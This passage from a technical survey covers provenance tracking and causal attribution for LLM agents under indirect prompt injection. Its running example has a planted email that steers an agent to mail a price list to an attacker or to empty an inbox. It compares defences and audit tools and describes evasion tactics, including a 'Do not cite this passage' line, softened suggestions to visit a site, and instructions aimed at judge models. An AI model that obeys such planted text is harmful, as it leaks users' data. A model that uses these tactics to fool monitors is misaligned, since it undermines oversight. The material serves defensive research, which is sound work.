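### The arithmetic of a 50-call session

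Suppose an agent makes *n* calls and the harness never removes anything from the context. On Cai and colleagues' definition of the context, the second call then depends on one earlier call, the third on two, and so on. The number of edges between calls is

*0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2*

If a provenance graph links each call to every earlier call, a 50-call session has 1,225 edges and a 100-call session has 4,950, about four times as many. If each call in the 50-call session used the results of at most two earlier calls, at most 97 of the 1,225 edges would be real dependencies and at least 92% would be false.

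In a session of *n* calls, an untrusted result at call *k* marks the *n − k* calls that follow. In a 50-call session, an untrusted page at call 3 therefore marks 47 calls. A second untrusted page at call 10 adds another source to the labels of 40 calls but marks no new ones, so the number of marked calls depends only on when the first untrusted read occurs. An agent that read nothing from outside until call 45 would have only five marked calls, but many tasks begin with reading email.

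BEEP reduced this kind of growth on ordinary computers by splitting a program at each pass through its event-handling loop. An agent's loop is easier to find than Firefox's because the harness runs it, but splitting the session there doesn't help as long as each pass receives the text of all the earlier ones. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls tracking labels through a language model an open problem. For now, a cautious harness has to keep using the union rule.

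### Why a summary keeps the labels

Replacing old parts of the context with a summary doesn't justify clearing any of their labels. The model read all of the old text while it wrote the summary, so any of it could have affected the result.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, give a general rule for combining data that covers this case. Each value has a set of origins *O*, a trust level *τ* and a set of outstanding checks *B*. When the agent combines two values, the result is

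*merge(⟨O₁, τ₁, B₁⟩, ⟨O₂, τ₂, B₂⟩) = ⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), B₁ ∪ B₂⟩*

If the harness had summarised the running example after call 4, the summary's origins would include E1, E2, E3 and P, and it would get the trust level of the least trusted of them. Even a line about the price list would be labelled with E2, because E2 could have changed how the model described the file. That label would be right even if the summary contained no words from E2, since a planted instruction can also make the model leave something out.

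Under whole-context labels, the summary makes little difference, because later calls carried all four names anyway. It does more harm to finer methods that track whether a value came from E1 or E2. A harness could avoid some of the merging by having the model summarise each email in a separate context. That would take more model calls, and each summary would miss anything that made sense only in combination with the other emails.

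### Planning in a separate context

The closest counterpart to an execution unit is a second context that never receives the untrusted text. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024) describes an early such design, which labels information as trusted or untrusted and lets only trusted information into the planning stage.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates a planner from an isolated model as FIDES does, but its planner writes the whole plan in advance, as a program based on the user's request. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Wang and colleagues' survey describes this as separating control flow from data flow, which here means separating the choice of calls from the values passed to those calls.

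For the supplier emails, the program could follow the same steps as FIDES, and the interpreter's record would connect only the emails and the price list to the note. Call 5 would not happen, because the planner wrote the program before anyone opened the inbox, and E2 cannot add a line to it. As with FIDES, E2 could still corrupt the note.

Call 2 would probably not happen either. The planner has not read E1, so it has no information about the link. CaMeL works best when the user's request contains enough information to plan the whole task, and it fails at many tasks when the request does not.

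It is hard to say how many legitimate tasks CaMeL loses, because the available figures come from the developers of competing defences. *Agent-Sentry* reports that CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini blocked 99.3% of attacks but scored only 31% on legitimate tasks, in a test that combined AgentDojo with AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks. Each run took about 27 seconds, compared with about four for *Agent-Sentry*. On AgentDojo alone, with the same model, Fan and colleagues also measured 31%, while Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, report 48%. The gap between those two results suggests that the set-up matters a good deal. In all three tests, CaMeL came well behind the testers' own defence.

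### Dropping the labels of text that made no difference

A harness can also keep a single context and check which parts of it the output needed. *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) calls the usual accumulation of labels "label creep" and reduces it by rerunning the model on a smaller context.

Suppose a model receives prompt *x* and documents *C*, and writes output *y*. The harness removes the documents that have a more restrictive label than it would like, which leaves a smaller set *C′*. It then measures how surprising *y* would be to a model that saw only *C′*. The measure is perplexity, which is lower when the model finds the text more likely:

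*PPL(y | x, C) = (∏ p(yᵢ | x, C, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁))^(−1/|y|)*

Here *yᵢ* is the *i*th token of the output and *|y|* is the number of tokens. The harness accepts the smaller context if

*PPL(y | x, C′) − PPL(y | x, C) ≤ λ*

where *λ* is a tolerance that the developer chooses. The harness then runs the model again on *C′* alone and uses the new output in place of the old one.

The rerun makes the label safe. The model writes the new output without receiving the removed documents, so they cannot have influenced it. The search for *C′* is a heuristic, and a planted instruction might mislead it, but a bad search can at worst produce a poor answer or keep a label unnecessarily.

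Siddiqui and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that looks up the population of New York. A trusted search result gives about 8.4 million, and an untrusted one gives around 8 million. The agent can answer from the trusted result alone, so the answer doesn't need an untrusted label.

If the only labels are trusted and untrusted, the harness has one smaller context to try, but if each document has its own label, the number of combinations can double with every document. Siddiqui and colleagues tested this harder case on invented personal records, with 14 documents in each context and therefore 16,384 combinations. The search found exactly the right sets for 86% of questions with both the 7-billion and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. When they asked the model which documents had mattered, the smaller version was right 2% of the time and the larger one 13%. These results are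 a good reason not to rely on an agent's own account of its sources, although the models are old and newer ones would probably do better.

The results on news articles were weaker. Even with an ideal retrieval system, the search improved 57% of the improvable labels with the smaller model and 39% with the larger one. In a test on agent conversations, it improved the label in more than 85% of cases, but only 20 of the 40 conversations had a label that could be improved. Most of the tests used a reference answer as *y* instead of the model's own output.

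In the running example, the user's request alone would probably lead the agent to read the price list, so the harness could remove the untrusted label from call 3. It would have to keep the label on call 5, because the model would be very unlikely to write the attacker's address without having seen it. With one label per item, the search would probably narrow the possible sources of call 5 to E2. If page P contained the same instruction, the search could return E2 and P as alternatives, and an investigator still would not know which one the model had followed.

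The safety guarantee is also less useful after an attack. It applies to the new output, but call 5 came from the original run, in which the model had read everything. For an investigator, the search is a series of counterfactual tests that provide evidence about the call but no guarantee. Costa and colleagues say that FIDES could accommodate this method, but they left it out for simplicity.

Newer methods try to measure influence with fewer reruns. *Sightline* (2026) uses attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier parts of its input. It proves that, to a first approximation, an input can affect the output only through attention to it. An input that receives no attention therefore has no influence, but a small amount of attention does not prove that an input was harmless. In an agent test, *Sightline* removed about half of the labels that came from inputs that had not affected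 the output, and the other half remained as false dependencies. It can study a closed model by using an open one as a stand-in.

*GIF* (2026) makes small changes to the numerical representation of each piece of input and calculates how much information about those changes reaches the output. Someone then has to decide how much influence is too much, which is awkward for an agent because an important decision can carry very little information. In the supplier case, whether to send an email is a yes-or-no decision that carries at most one bit, but that bit matters more than the whole text of the summary.

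### Giving each argument its own label

The previous methods usually give a whole output one label, but argument-level provenance allows finer distinctions. Fan and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise a website and email the summary to the user's boss. The website should determine the body of the email but not the recipient, and a single label on the call cannot express that difference.

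The table applies this to the five calls. It assumes that the user's request named prices.csv.

| Call | Arguments and their origins | Marked by the whole-context label? | Marked by a label on any argument? | Marked by a label on a destination? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start date, from U | No | No | No |
| 2 | Web address, from E1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | File path, from U | Yes | No | No |
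| 4 | Summary text, from the emails, P and F | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 | Recipient, from E2; attachment, from U | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total | | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Call 3 drops out because its only argument came from the user. Call 4 drops out if the harness counts only destinations, such as web addresses and recipients, because the text of a note is not a destination. Call 2 stays in both counts because an outsider chose the address that the agent fetched, even though the fetch caused no harm.

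The shorter labels help an investigator more than the shorter list of calls does. The recipient in call 5 is labelled with E2 alone, while the whole-context label also included E1, E3 and P. However, an investigator who followed only destinations would ignore the note, which E2 might have corrupted.

### Which arguments carry authority

Fan and colleagues turn the distinction between destinations and content into a defence called PACT. Each tool has a contract that gives every argument one of six roles:

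- **Target:** where something goes, such as a recipient or web address.
- **Command:** something that a program will execute.
- **Credential:** a secret, such as a password.
- **Content:** text that the tool only carries, such as the body of an email.
- **Selector:** which object the tool should act on.
- **Control:** a setting that changes how the tool behaves.

The contract also sets the minimum trust level for each argument and lists any forbidden origins. Just before a call, PACT checks every argument against its contract and blocks the call if any argument fails. In call 5, the recipient is a target and came from an outside email, so PACT would block the call. It would allow call 4 because the emails supplied only content.

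A trusted procedure can approve a value that fails a check, but the approval applies only to a particular role, and the value keeps its origins. This is better for tracing than an endorsement that removes the label, because an investigator can still see that the value came from E2.

Fan and colleagues first tested PACT on 17 scenarios in which they supplied the correct roles and origins. PACT allowed every legitimate action and blocked every attack, while their version of CaMeL allowed only a third of the legitimate actions. The comparison is a little unfair because they built the scenarios around calls that mix trusted and untrusted arguments, and compared PACT with simplified reimplementations of the other systems. They also class CaMeL as a defence that judges whole calls, although its interpreter tracks individual values and so has the information to judge each argument separately.

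On AgentDojo, PACT had to work out roles and origins by itself. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 46% of legitimate tasks, compared with 31% under CaMeL and 60% with no defence. PACT blocked all the attacks on the three strongest models. But there were only 27 attack tasks, and judging by the percentages, between one and three succeeded against the undefended agents. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how PACT would do against a determined attacker. For two weaker models, the paper reports PACT's security as 96.3% in the text but 100% in the table.

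PACT finds a value's origin by looking for exact matches, then applying rules, then using a language model for the remaining cases. On 20 real tools, it assigned the right role to 87% of arguments but found the right origin for only 77%. The origin errors mostly affected chains from a web page to an email. An investigator who relied on these labels in the supplier case could easily reach the wrong item.

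Keeping origins across several calls is essential. When Fan and colleagues removed that part of PACT in a controlled test, untrusted text could lose its label by passing through another tool. The share of attacks blocked fell from 100% to 80%, although legitimate tasks still succeeded.

### Counting untrusted hops

*Agent-Sentry* records the sources of each argument and whether the agent copied the value word for word, derived it or generated it. The agent supplies this information itself, in required fields that the harness adds to each tool's description and removes before it runs the tool.

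From the resulting graph, *Agent-Sentry* calculates how far a value has travelled through untrusted tools. If *S* is the set of calls that supplied an argument, its untrusted hop depth is

*depth(S) = max d(c), over every call c in S*

*d(c) = 0 if c used a trusted tool*

*d(c) = 1 + max depth(Sₐ), over every argument a of c, if c used an untrusted tool*

where *Sₐ* is the set of calls that supplied argument *a*. A value from the user's prompt has depth 0.

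The recipient in call 5 came from the untrusted inbox, which the agent opened with a date from the user, so the depth is 1. If the address had come from page P, the depth would be 2, because the agent found P through a link in an email. *Agent-Sentry* treats a depth of two or more as a sign that an injection has passed through several sources.

Depth alone is a poor guide, as the supplier example shows. The summary in call 4 drew on page P, so the harmless note has depth 2 and the harmful email has depth 1. A trusted tool also resets the count, so if the agent had saved the attacker's address in a trusted contact list and then looked it up, the email's depth would be 0.

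*Agent-Sentry* therefore uses depth as only one of 17 features in a classifier that learns from earlier runs. If the classifier's confidence in a call is low, a second check compares important values with a list of those seen in legitimate runs. A language model judges anything still unclear.

On its own benchmark of 5,380 runs, *Agent-Sentry* blocked 96.8% of attacks and allowed 96.4% of legitimate runs. On unseen runs from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, the same classifier, trained partly on other runs from those benchmarks, blocked 91% and allowed 69%. A version with fixed detectors did better, blocking 93% and allowing 87%. The headline results for those benchmarks, 94.3% blocked and 95.1% allowed, come from tuning the detectors and the list on the same runs used for the test. The paper argues that this gives the system the same information competing systems have, but the lower figures better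 indicate how it would perform on new tasks.

The agent's report of its own sources is the weak point for an investigator, because a model influenced by E2 might wrongly attribute the recipient to the user. *Agent-Sentry* checks whether each value appears word for word in an earlier untrusted result, which would catch that false attribution but might miss a reworded value.

### Comparing what happened with what the user asked for

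Wang, Li and Tian's system, AuthGraph, builds two graphs. A planner builds the first from only the user's request and the list of tools. This graph lists the expected calls and, for each important argument, the tools that may supply its value. A second model builds the other graph from the full session, including any planted text. An attacker may mislead this second model, but Wang, Li and Tian accept this risk because the final check relies on the recorded calls and the original tool results.

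In their example, a user asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel. A hotel listing contains a planted instruction to use flight code EVIL-123. The first graph requires the flight code to come from the flight search, so the checker looks for EVIL-123 in the search results, doesn't find it and blocks the booking.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AuthGraph reduced the attack success rate from 40% to 1%, and the agent completed 76% of tasks. On AgentDyn, it reduced the rate from 39% to 2%, and the agent completed 51% of tasks. The tests exclude attacks that change only the agent's written answer, tasks where the user tells the agent to do what an email says, and attacks where the permitted source contains the false value.

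That last exclusion matters when the recipient's address comes from the inbox. Suppose the user had asked the agent to send the price list to the supplier who requested it by email. The first graph would have to accept a recipient from read_inbox. The address in E2 also came from read_inbox, so it would pass. AuthGraph would need to identify individual emails to tell the two addresses apart.

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) presents ProvenanceGuard, a system that deals with honest mistakes. In one example, a user asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel, and the agent tries to send him $30 instead. ProvenanceGuard checks in turn whether the tool suits the request, whether each argument has support in the session, and whether the request has only one reasonable interpretation.

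With 11 models, ProvenanceGuard reduced the average error rate on faulty actions from 44.3% to 2.1% on one benchmark and from 32.4% to 18.7% on another, compared with asking a model to judge the action. It also interrupted fewer runs that would have succeeded. These figures do not measure resistance to planted instructions. E2 is part of the session, so a check that looks only for support there might accept the attacker's address as properly sourced.

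### When planted text supplies no argument

The main objection to argument labels is that planted text can cause a call without supplying any of its arguments. Suppose E2 had told the agent to empty the inbox with clear_inbox, a tool that takes no arguments. The whole-context label would still mark this call, but argument labels would have nothing to mark, so the graph would be missing the edge the investigator needed between E2 and the call.

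Fan and colleagues say that PACT does not cover attacks in which the model chooses a dangerous tool but fills in only trusted values.

*Agent-Sentry* claims that an injected action always has at least one argument from an untrusted source, which would be false for clear_inbox because it has no arguments. The classifier could still catch the call, because some of its features describe the order of calls, and clear_inbox would be an unusual step after reading supplier emails. The judging model is also instructed to inspect untrusted results that the agent did not cite, but clear_inbox would never reach it, because the second check, as the rules are written, allows any call without arguments. The classifier would therefore have to block the call outright.

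The systems that start from the user's request do better. CaMeL's program would contain no line that empties the inbox. AuthGraph would notice that the tool is missing from its list of expected calls, then decide whether the extra step could reasonably belong to the task. In the travel example, it permits an unplanned look at the calendar but stops an unplanned visit to a web page. ProvenanceGuard requires some part of the user's request to justify the tool:

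*ToolProven(t, q, D) = there is a document d in D and a subtask s such that d describes t, s contributes to q, and d is relevant to s*

Here *t* is the tool, *q* is the user's request and *D* is the tool documentation. The definition leaves out the session history, so an instruction in E2 cannot count as a reason to use clear_inbox.

A plan based on the request can still contain a choice that untrusted text decides. If the user had asked the agent to empty the inbox once all the prices matched, E2 could make the comparison come out as a match. The call would be in the plan, and no argument would come from E2. *SPA* (2026) handles this with a program-counter label, which records what data determined whether a step would run. For a step that uses variables *x₁* to *xₙ*, the combined label is

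*λ(step) = pc ⊔ λ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(xₙ)*

where *pc* is the program-counter label and ⊔ combines labels cautiously. A step with no variables still has the label *pc*, so clear_inbox would be marked as untrusted.

Permissive propagation tests the model's whole output, including the choice of tool, so it does not need a special rule. Without E2 in the context, the model would be unlikely to output clear_inbox, so the label would stay.

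Other recent work also checks the decision to make a call separately from the call's arguments. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, proposes one check for protected arguments and another for the call itself. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) labels each part of the context separately for the choice of tool and for each argument, because a text may be allowed to influence one but not the other.

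An investigator can use the same division and keep two records for each call. The record for the recipient in call 5 would list only E2. The record for the decision to send an email would still list E1, E2, E3 and P, because an ordinary agent makes that decision with all of them in its context. To shorten that second list, the investigator has to rerun step 5 without some of them.

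## Testing whether a retrieved text caused the call

Two kinds of evidence can connect E2 to call 5. A content match shows that something in the email, such as the outside address, also appears in the call's arguments. A counterfactual test removes or neutralises the email and checks whether the agent still makes the call.

Matching and counterfactual testing cannot replace each other. E3 might mention prices.csv by coincidence, so a match alone doesn't show that E3 caused the call. An instruction to run clear_inbox would leave nothing to match, but a counterfactual test could still detect its influence.

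NeuroTaint, the auditing tool by Cai and colleagues, looks for content matches first and considers a counterfactual only if it finds none.

### Four ways to match a source with a call

NeuroTaint builds a provenance graph with one node per tool call. Each node records the call's tool, arguments, taint labels and session. Each edge records a taint label, a confidence score and the analysis stage that found the connection. The labels stay with anything the agent saves to memory. When the agent calls a sink, NeuroTaint compares each argument *a* with every source text *s* that has a path to the call, in up to four stages.

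It starts with a planted marker. Whenever a source tool returns a result, NeuroTaint adds a unique string *κ* to it. If *κ* turns up in a later argument, the agent copied it from that result:

*σ₁ = 1 if κ occurs in a, and 0 otherwise*

Next, it looks for partly copied text. It finds the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of elements that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed:

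*σ₂ = |LCS(s, a)| / min(|s|, |a|)*

A score of 0.15 normally counts as a match. Cai and colleagues chose a low threshold because arguments tend to be short, but 0.15 seems very low. If the comparison is word by word, a ten-word argument needs only two words in common with the source. A character-by-character comparison would be even looser, since a long web page contains the letters of almost any short phrase in the right order.

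The third stage catches rewording. A small language model turns each text into a list of numbers, *e(s)* or *e(a)*, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. NeuroTaint measures the angle between them:

*σ₃ = e(s) · e(a) / (‖e(s)‖ ‖e(a)‖)*

The usual threshold is 0.60, rising to 0.85 for material the agent retrieved from memory or a document store.

A planted sentence in a long page may have little effect on the similarity score for the whole page. In the last stage, NeuroTaint therefore splits the source into chunks *c* of a few sentences and uses the best match:

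*σ₄ = max σ₃(c, a), over every chunk c of s*

This stage also has a coverage threshold of 0.10, although Cai and colleagues give no formula for coverage.

In the supplier case, the marker check would probably find nothing, because an agent has no reason to put a random string in the recipient field. The second stage would find the attacker's whole address in E2, which gives a score of 1. NeuroTaint would then report a flow from E2 to call 5 without evaluating a counterfactual. Page P would match equally well if it contained the same address.

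The marker also changes what the agent reads. It must be present during the run, so an investigator can't use this stage on an old log recorded without it. Cai and colleagues claim that a marker at the end of a document survives summaries that cut off the end, which seems backwards, since the cut would remove the marker.

### Asking a model what the agent would have done

If all four stages find nothing, NeuroTaint replaces the source text with a neutral result, such as a message that the search found no relevant information. A judging model receives the original and changed histories and judges whether the agent would still make the same call after the change. If it judges that the agent would not, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the call. NeuroTaint takes the confidence score directly from the judging model's answer.

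NeuroTaint tests each source separately and reports the one with the highest score. If two sources caused the call jointly, it reports both.

The prompt that Cai and colleagues print has a model predict the agent's behaviour rather than rerunning the agent, although in one example they describe the test as querying the agent again. The queries average only 457 tokens, even though each is supposed to contain the history twice. That may be enough for a short test case, but a real session with three emails and a web page could be many times longer. The judging model also reads the planted text, so an attacker could include instructions for that model in it.

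Such a prediction is weak evidence. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) cites a benchmark in which models read transcripts of failed agent runs and tried to pick the step that caused the failure. The best accuracy was about 14%. Judging a single source is a different task, and newer models may do better, but the low figure is a good reason to rerun the agent when possible.

### What the TaintBench results show

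Cai and colleagues built a benchmark, TaintBench, because they knew of none that labelled flows from sources to sinks. It has 400 scenarios, 20 for each of 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, text from a source is supposed to reach or influence a sink. In the other half, the agent uses both a source and a sink, but the source is not supposed to influence the call.

With GPT-4.1 mini as the agent, NeuroTaint had a precision of 0.921 and a recall of 0.935. Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. Each scenario ran five times, and a majority of runs decided the result. The audit averaged 0.25 seconds per unit of execution.

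The table shows the share of real flows that each system found, according to the evidence needed to find them.

| Evidence needed | Scenarios | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted marker | 15 | 100% | 60% |
| Copied or partly copied text | 45 | 100% | 80% |
| Similar meaning | 85 | 88% | 47% |
| Similarity to a fragment | 15 | 100% | 40% |
| Causal check | 40 | 93% | 43% |

Cai and colleagues call this an ablation, which means removing part of a system to see what changes, but they kept every stage running. The table shows which kinds of scenario NeuroTaint handles well, but not how much the other stages would have caught if one were missing.

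NeuroTaint missed 13 flows. Ten depended on similar meaning, usually after the agent had reworded the text several times, and three needed the causal check. It also raised 16 false alarms, including one in each of the 14 scenarios where the source and the output merely shared a topic. These false alarms would matter in the supplier case, because an honest summary of supplier prices will resemble every supplier email, whether or not that email influenced it.

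The comparison with FIDES is also lopsided. Costa and colleagues designed FIDES to refuse risky calls, and a path from a source to a sink is enough reason to refuse one. Many of its false alarms on TaintBench therefore result from intended caution. It also flagged nothing in four of the frameworks, which looks more like a set-up problem than a limit of the method. Leaving out those four would raise its F1 score to about 0.58, still far below NeuroTaint's. The two systems scored nearly the same on two existing benchmarks that label unsafe actions instead of flows.

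The same researchers designed the scenarios and the detector, and the scenario types closely follow NeuroTaint's stages. Two of them independently reviewed all the labels and fixed them before the comparison, which prevents some errors but doesn't make the benchmark independent. They also used a stricter similarity threshold of 0.95 for what they call safe-control policies. If these are the harmless control scenarios, NeuroTaint was less likely to raise an alarm in the cases it was supposed to clear, which inflates its precision.

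NeuroTaint's recall fell to 0.547 when the agent was Claude Opus 4.6. Stronger models sometimes refused to follow the planted text, which left no harmful flow to detect. These refusals still count as misses because each scenario is labeled by what it was designed to produce, so the recall figures reflect both the agent's resistance and the detector's mistakes.

### Rerunning the agent from a saved context

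If the harness has saved the exact input to step 5, an investigator can run the step again:

1. Send the saved input to the same model several times and count how often it requests call 5. The test harness records these requests but doesn't carry them out.
2. Replace E2 with a harmless email in the same format and leave everything else unchanged.
3. Send the changed input to the model the same number of times and count again.

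The counts below are invented. A run counts as call 5 if the model asks to email the price list to the outside address.

| Input to step 5 | Runs | Runs with call 5 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With E2 | 20 | 17 | 0.85 |
| With E2 replaced | 20 | 1 | 0.05 |

The estimated effect of E2 is

*0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80*

The estimate is rough because there were so few runs, but a 95% interval for the difference, about 0.52 to 0.91, leaves little doubt that E2 had a large effect.

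The source of the address in the one remaining call still needs an explanation. Page P might contain the address, or the model might have copied it from E2 into note N, which is still in the input.

To find E2's whole effect, the investigator would have to replace it just after call 1 and let the agent redo everything that followed. *CausalFlow* (2026) diagnoses failed tasks with this kind of rerun. It replaces one step, reruns all the later steps and checks whether the task then succeeds. A full rerun needs safe substitutes for the tools, and recorded results don't cover calls that the agent didn't make in the original run. Shah tested reruns only with simulated tools.

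Reruns can also help find the step at which the agent committed to an action. If the model wrote at step 4 that it would email the price list next, call 5 would only carry out that decision. Shah's system redraws the model's output at a chosen step, without changing the input, and lets the run continue. Redrawing an early step also redraws everything after it, so even an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which redrawing still has a clear effect on the outcome. This method worked on a small artificial example with a known answer.

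Models on shared servers can give different answers to the same input even at a temperature of zero, partly because the calculations vary with how many requests the server handles together. Shah's system reports how often a replay reproduces the original action. A local model that handled one request at a time, with a fixed random seed, reproduced its runs exactly.

*AgentSentry* (2026), a different system from *Agent-Sentry*, also varies the user's request. It reruns a step with all four combinations of an original or masked request and an original or cleaned tool result. If call 5 still occurred when the price-comparison request was masked, but not when the emails were cleaned, the instruction must have come from the emails. If call 5 occurred only when both the request and the emails were left intact, the planted text probably relied on the user's task.

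### When either of two texts would be enough

Suppose E2 and page P contain the same instruction, and either would be enough to make the agent send the price list. Removing only one changes nothing because the other remains. An investigator who removed one item at a time would wrongly conclude that neither caused the call. NeuroTaint's causal check has the same weakness, since it neutralises one source at a time.

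In the opposite case, the agent needs both texts to make the call. E2 might contain an instruction to send the price list to the audit contact, while P contains the contact's address. Removing either text prevents the call, so each seems fully responsible.

| Texts in the context | Does call 5 occur if either is enough? | Does call 5 occur if both are needed? |
|---|---|---|
| E2 and P | Yes | Yes |
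| E2 only | Yes | No |
| P only | Yes | No |
| Neither | No | No |

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among members of a group, takes all these combinations into account. If *n* is the number of texts and *v(R)* is the share of runs in which call 5 occurs with only the texts in *R* present, the value of text *T* is

*φ(T) = Σ [|R|! (n − |R| − 1)! / n!] × [v(R ∪ {T}) − v(R)]*

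where the sum covers every set *R* that does not contain *T*. With only E2 and P, this becomes

*φ(E2) = ½[v({E2}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({E2, P}) − v({P})]*

If either text is enough, the result is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. If both are needed, it is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = ½. Shapley values therefore give E2 and P equal credit in both cases. This is fair, but the investigator can't tell from the values which case it was, so they should also keep the counts for each combination.

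Shah tested Shapley values on an artificial failure that needed two bad steps. The two steps received values of 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third step received almost nothing. The total was very close to the correct 0.91.

Each additional retrieved item doubles the number of subsets to test. The agent in the running example retrieved five items, which have 2⁵ = 32 subsets, so testing them all at 20 runs each takes 640 runs. Removing one item at a time takes 120 runs, 100 for the five changed contexts and 20 for the original. With 20 items there would be more than a million subsets.

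An investigator can usually avoid most of this work. Removing all the outside items at once shows whether they mattered. If the call stops, the investigator can then remove them in pairs. Five items have ten pairs, and removing E2 and P together would stop the call. If three items contained the instruction, removing any two would still leave a copy, but the first test would already have shown that the cause was among the outside items.

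### Rewriting the retrieved text instead of removing it

A removal test cannot distinguish an attack from ordinary use of information. Removing E1 would stop call 2 because the link came from E1, but this dependence doesn't show that E1 is malicious.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by rewriting retrieved text so that it keeps its facts but no longer reads as an instruction. The defence turns structured data, such as text that looks like a tool call, into ordinary prose, and turns direct commands into reported statements. For example, "Send the price list to this address" might become "The text states that the price list should be sent to this address." An optional third step weakens any reasons the text gives for acting.

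Each time the agent proposes a call, AttriGuard runs the same step again with the rewritten text. It keeps the agent's earlier actions fixed so the two runs can't diverge over several steps. If the second run calls the same tool with the same arguments, the harness carries out the original call. If the tool is the same but the arguments differ, another model checks whether the original call still fits the user's task. If the second run doesn't call the tool, the harness refuses the original call.

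In theory, AttriGuard measures how much the retrieved text's control over the agent changes the probability of a call *c*:

*CE(c) = log p(c) − log p⁰(c)*

Here *p⁰(c)* is the probability of the call when the text can still supply information but can no longer steer the agent. In practice, AttriGuard checks only whether the agent makes the call again in one rerun, so it doesn't need access to probabilities or the model's internals. An investigator with more time could repeat the rerun. If rewriting E2 produced the same invented counts as replacing it, the estimate would be log(0.85/0.05), or about 2.8.

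AttriGuard reduced the success rate of four standard attacks on AgentDojo to zero. On harmless tasks, the completion rate rose from 58% to 67% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and fell from 60% to 54% with Llama 3.3 70B. CaMeL completed 38% of the same tasks with Gemini and 37% with Llama. AttriGuard took about three times as long as an undefended agent and used about twice as many tokens with Llama. It also sometimes refused legitimate calls in long tasks, because every call has to pass its own test.

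He and colleagues then tested AttriGuard against an attacker who knew how it worked and could revise each attack up to 200 times. They used the strictest rewriting, although the main results came from a milder setting. Of 61 attacks, four succeeded with Gemini (6.6%) and six with Llama (9.8%). MELON, an earlier defence that had blocked the standard attacks on the same sample, failed in 82% of cases with Gemini. Allowing 500 attempts produced no more successes against AttriGuard.

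All the successful attacks made the agent visit a particular website. The attackers had reduced the planted text to a mild suggestion that more information was available there, and visiting a page can be a reasonable part of a research task. Call 2 in the running example is much like these visits. If the link in E1 led to an attacker's page, AttriGuard might well allow the call.

AttriGuard rewrites all the retrieved text together, so its refusal of call 5 would suggest that some of that text had caused the call but would not identify E2 as the source. An investigator can adapt the test by rewriting one item at a time, or several together if they might contain the same instruction.

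### Finding the responsible passage in a long context

Rerunning a step for every subset is impractical when the context contains hundreds of passages. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of tests by dividing the context into groups of passages, scoring each group's contribution to the output and keeping the five highest-scoring groups. It then splits those groups in half and repeats the process until each group contains a single passage. The scores combine Shapley values with two simpler tests, one that removes a group and one that uses it alone.

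Wang, Zou and colleagues tested this on long documents in which they had planted the same malicious instruction five times. The table shows results for MuSiQue, a set of questions that require information from several passages, using Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one passage at a time | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 |
| Ask the model to cite its sources | 0.22 | 0.17 | 2 |
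| Shapley values with five random orderings | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 |
| Use one passage at a time | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 |

Removing one passage at a time did badly because four copies of the instruction always remained, which is the problem the E2 and P example suggests. Testing each passage alone did as well as TracLLM, since each copy was enough by itself, and took about a hundredth of the time. But when an attack on GPT-4o mini needed two planted texts together, testing each passage alone found only 14% of the planted texts, while TracLLM found 95%. Testing each passage alone is still a sensible first step because it is quick.

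TracLLM always returned five passages in these tests, so when only one or two texts were planted, most of the passages were harmless. Removing the five passages and running the model again is a useful check. In one test with three planted instructions, this reduced the attack's success rate from 77% to 3%.

The search normally needs the probability of the original output, which many commercial models do not provide. For those models, TracLLM compares the wording of the new output with that of the original. For call 5, comparing the tool and recipient would probably be better, because the email's subject line can change without changing the attack.

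Wang, Zou and colleagues also prove that TracLLM finds all the responsible texts if it is allowed to return enough passages and either any one of the texts is enough to produce the output or the output needs all of them. The proof is reassuring for simple attacks, but a real context may mix these conditions. For example, E2 might need an address that both P and E3 contain.

The same tests give another reason not to rely on a model's own account. On one set of questions with planted false facts, GPT-4o identified the responsible passages with a precision of 0.88. When the attacker added "Do not cite this passage" to each one, precision fell to 0.50.

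*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of the reruns by measuring the model's attention to each passage. It averages only the highest attention weights in each passage, because most words carry little information about the passage's influence. It also repeats the measurement on random selections of passages. If several passages lead to the same output, attention may spread across them and make each seem unimportant, but a smaller selection is less likely to contain them all.

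AttnTrace had a precision and recall of 0.95 on HotpotQA, another question-answering dataset, compared with 0.80 for TracLLM. It took about 10 seconds per case, while TracLLM took more than 100. Wang, Geng and colleagues also report that it withstood an attack optimised to evade it.

AttnTrace needs access to the model's internal calculations, so for a closed model it relies on an open stand-in, as *Sightline* does. The stand-in's attention weights can identify passages worth testing, but an instruction that attracts a small open model's attention may have had no effect on the agent that made call 5. The investigator still has to rerun that agent without the suspicious passage.

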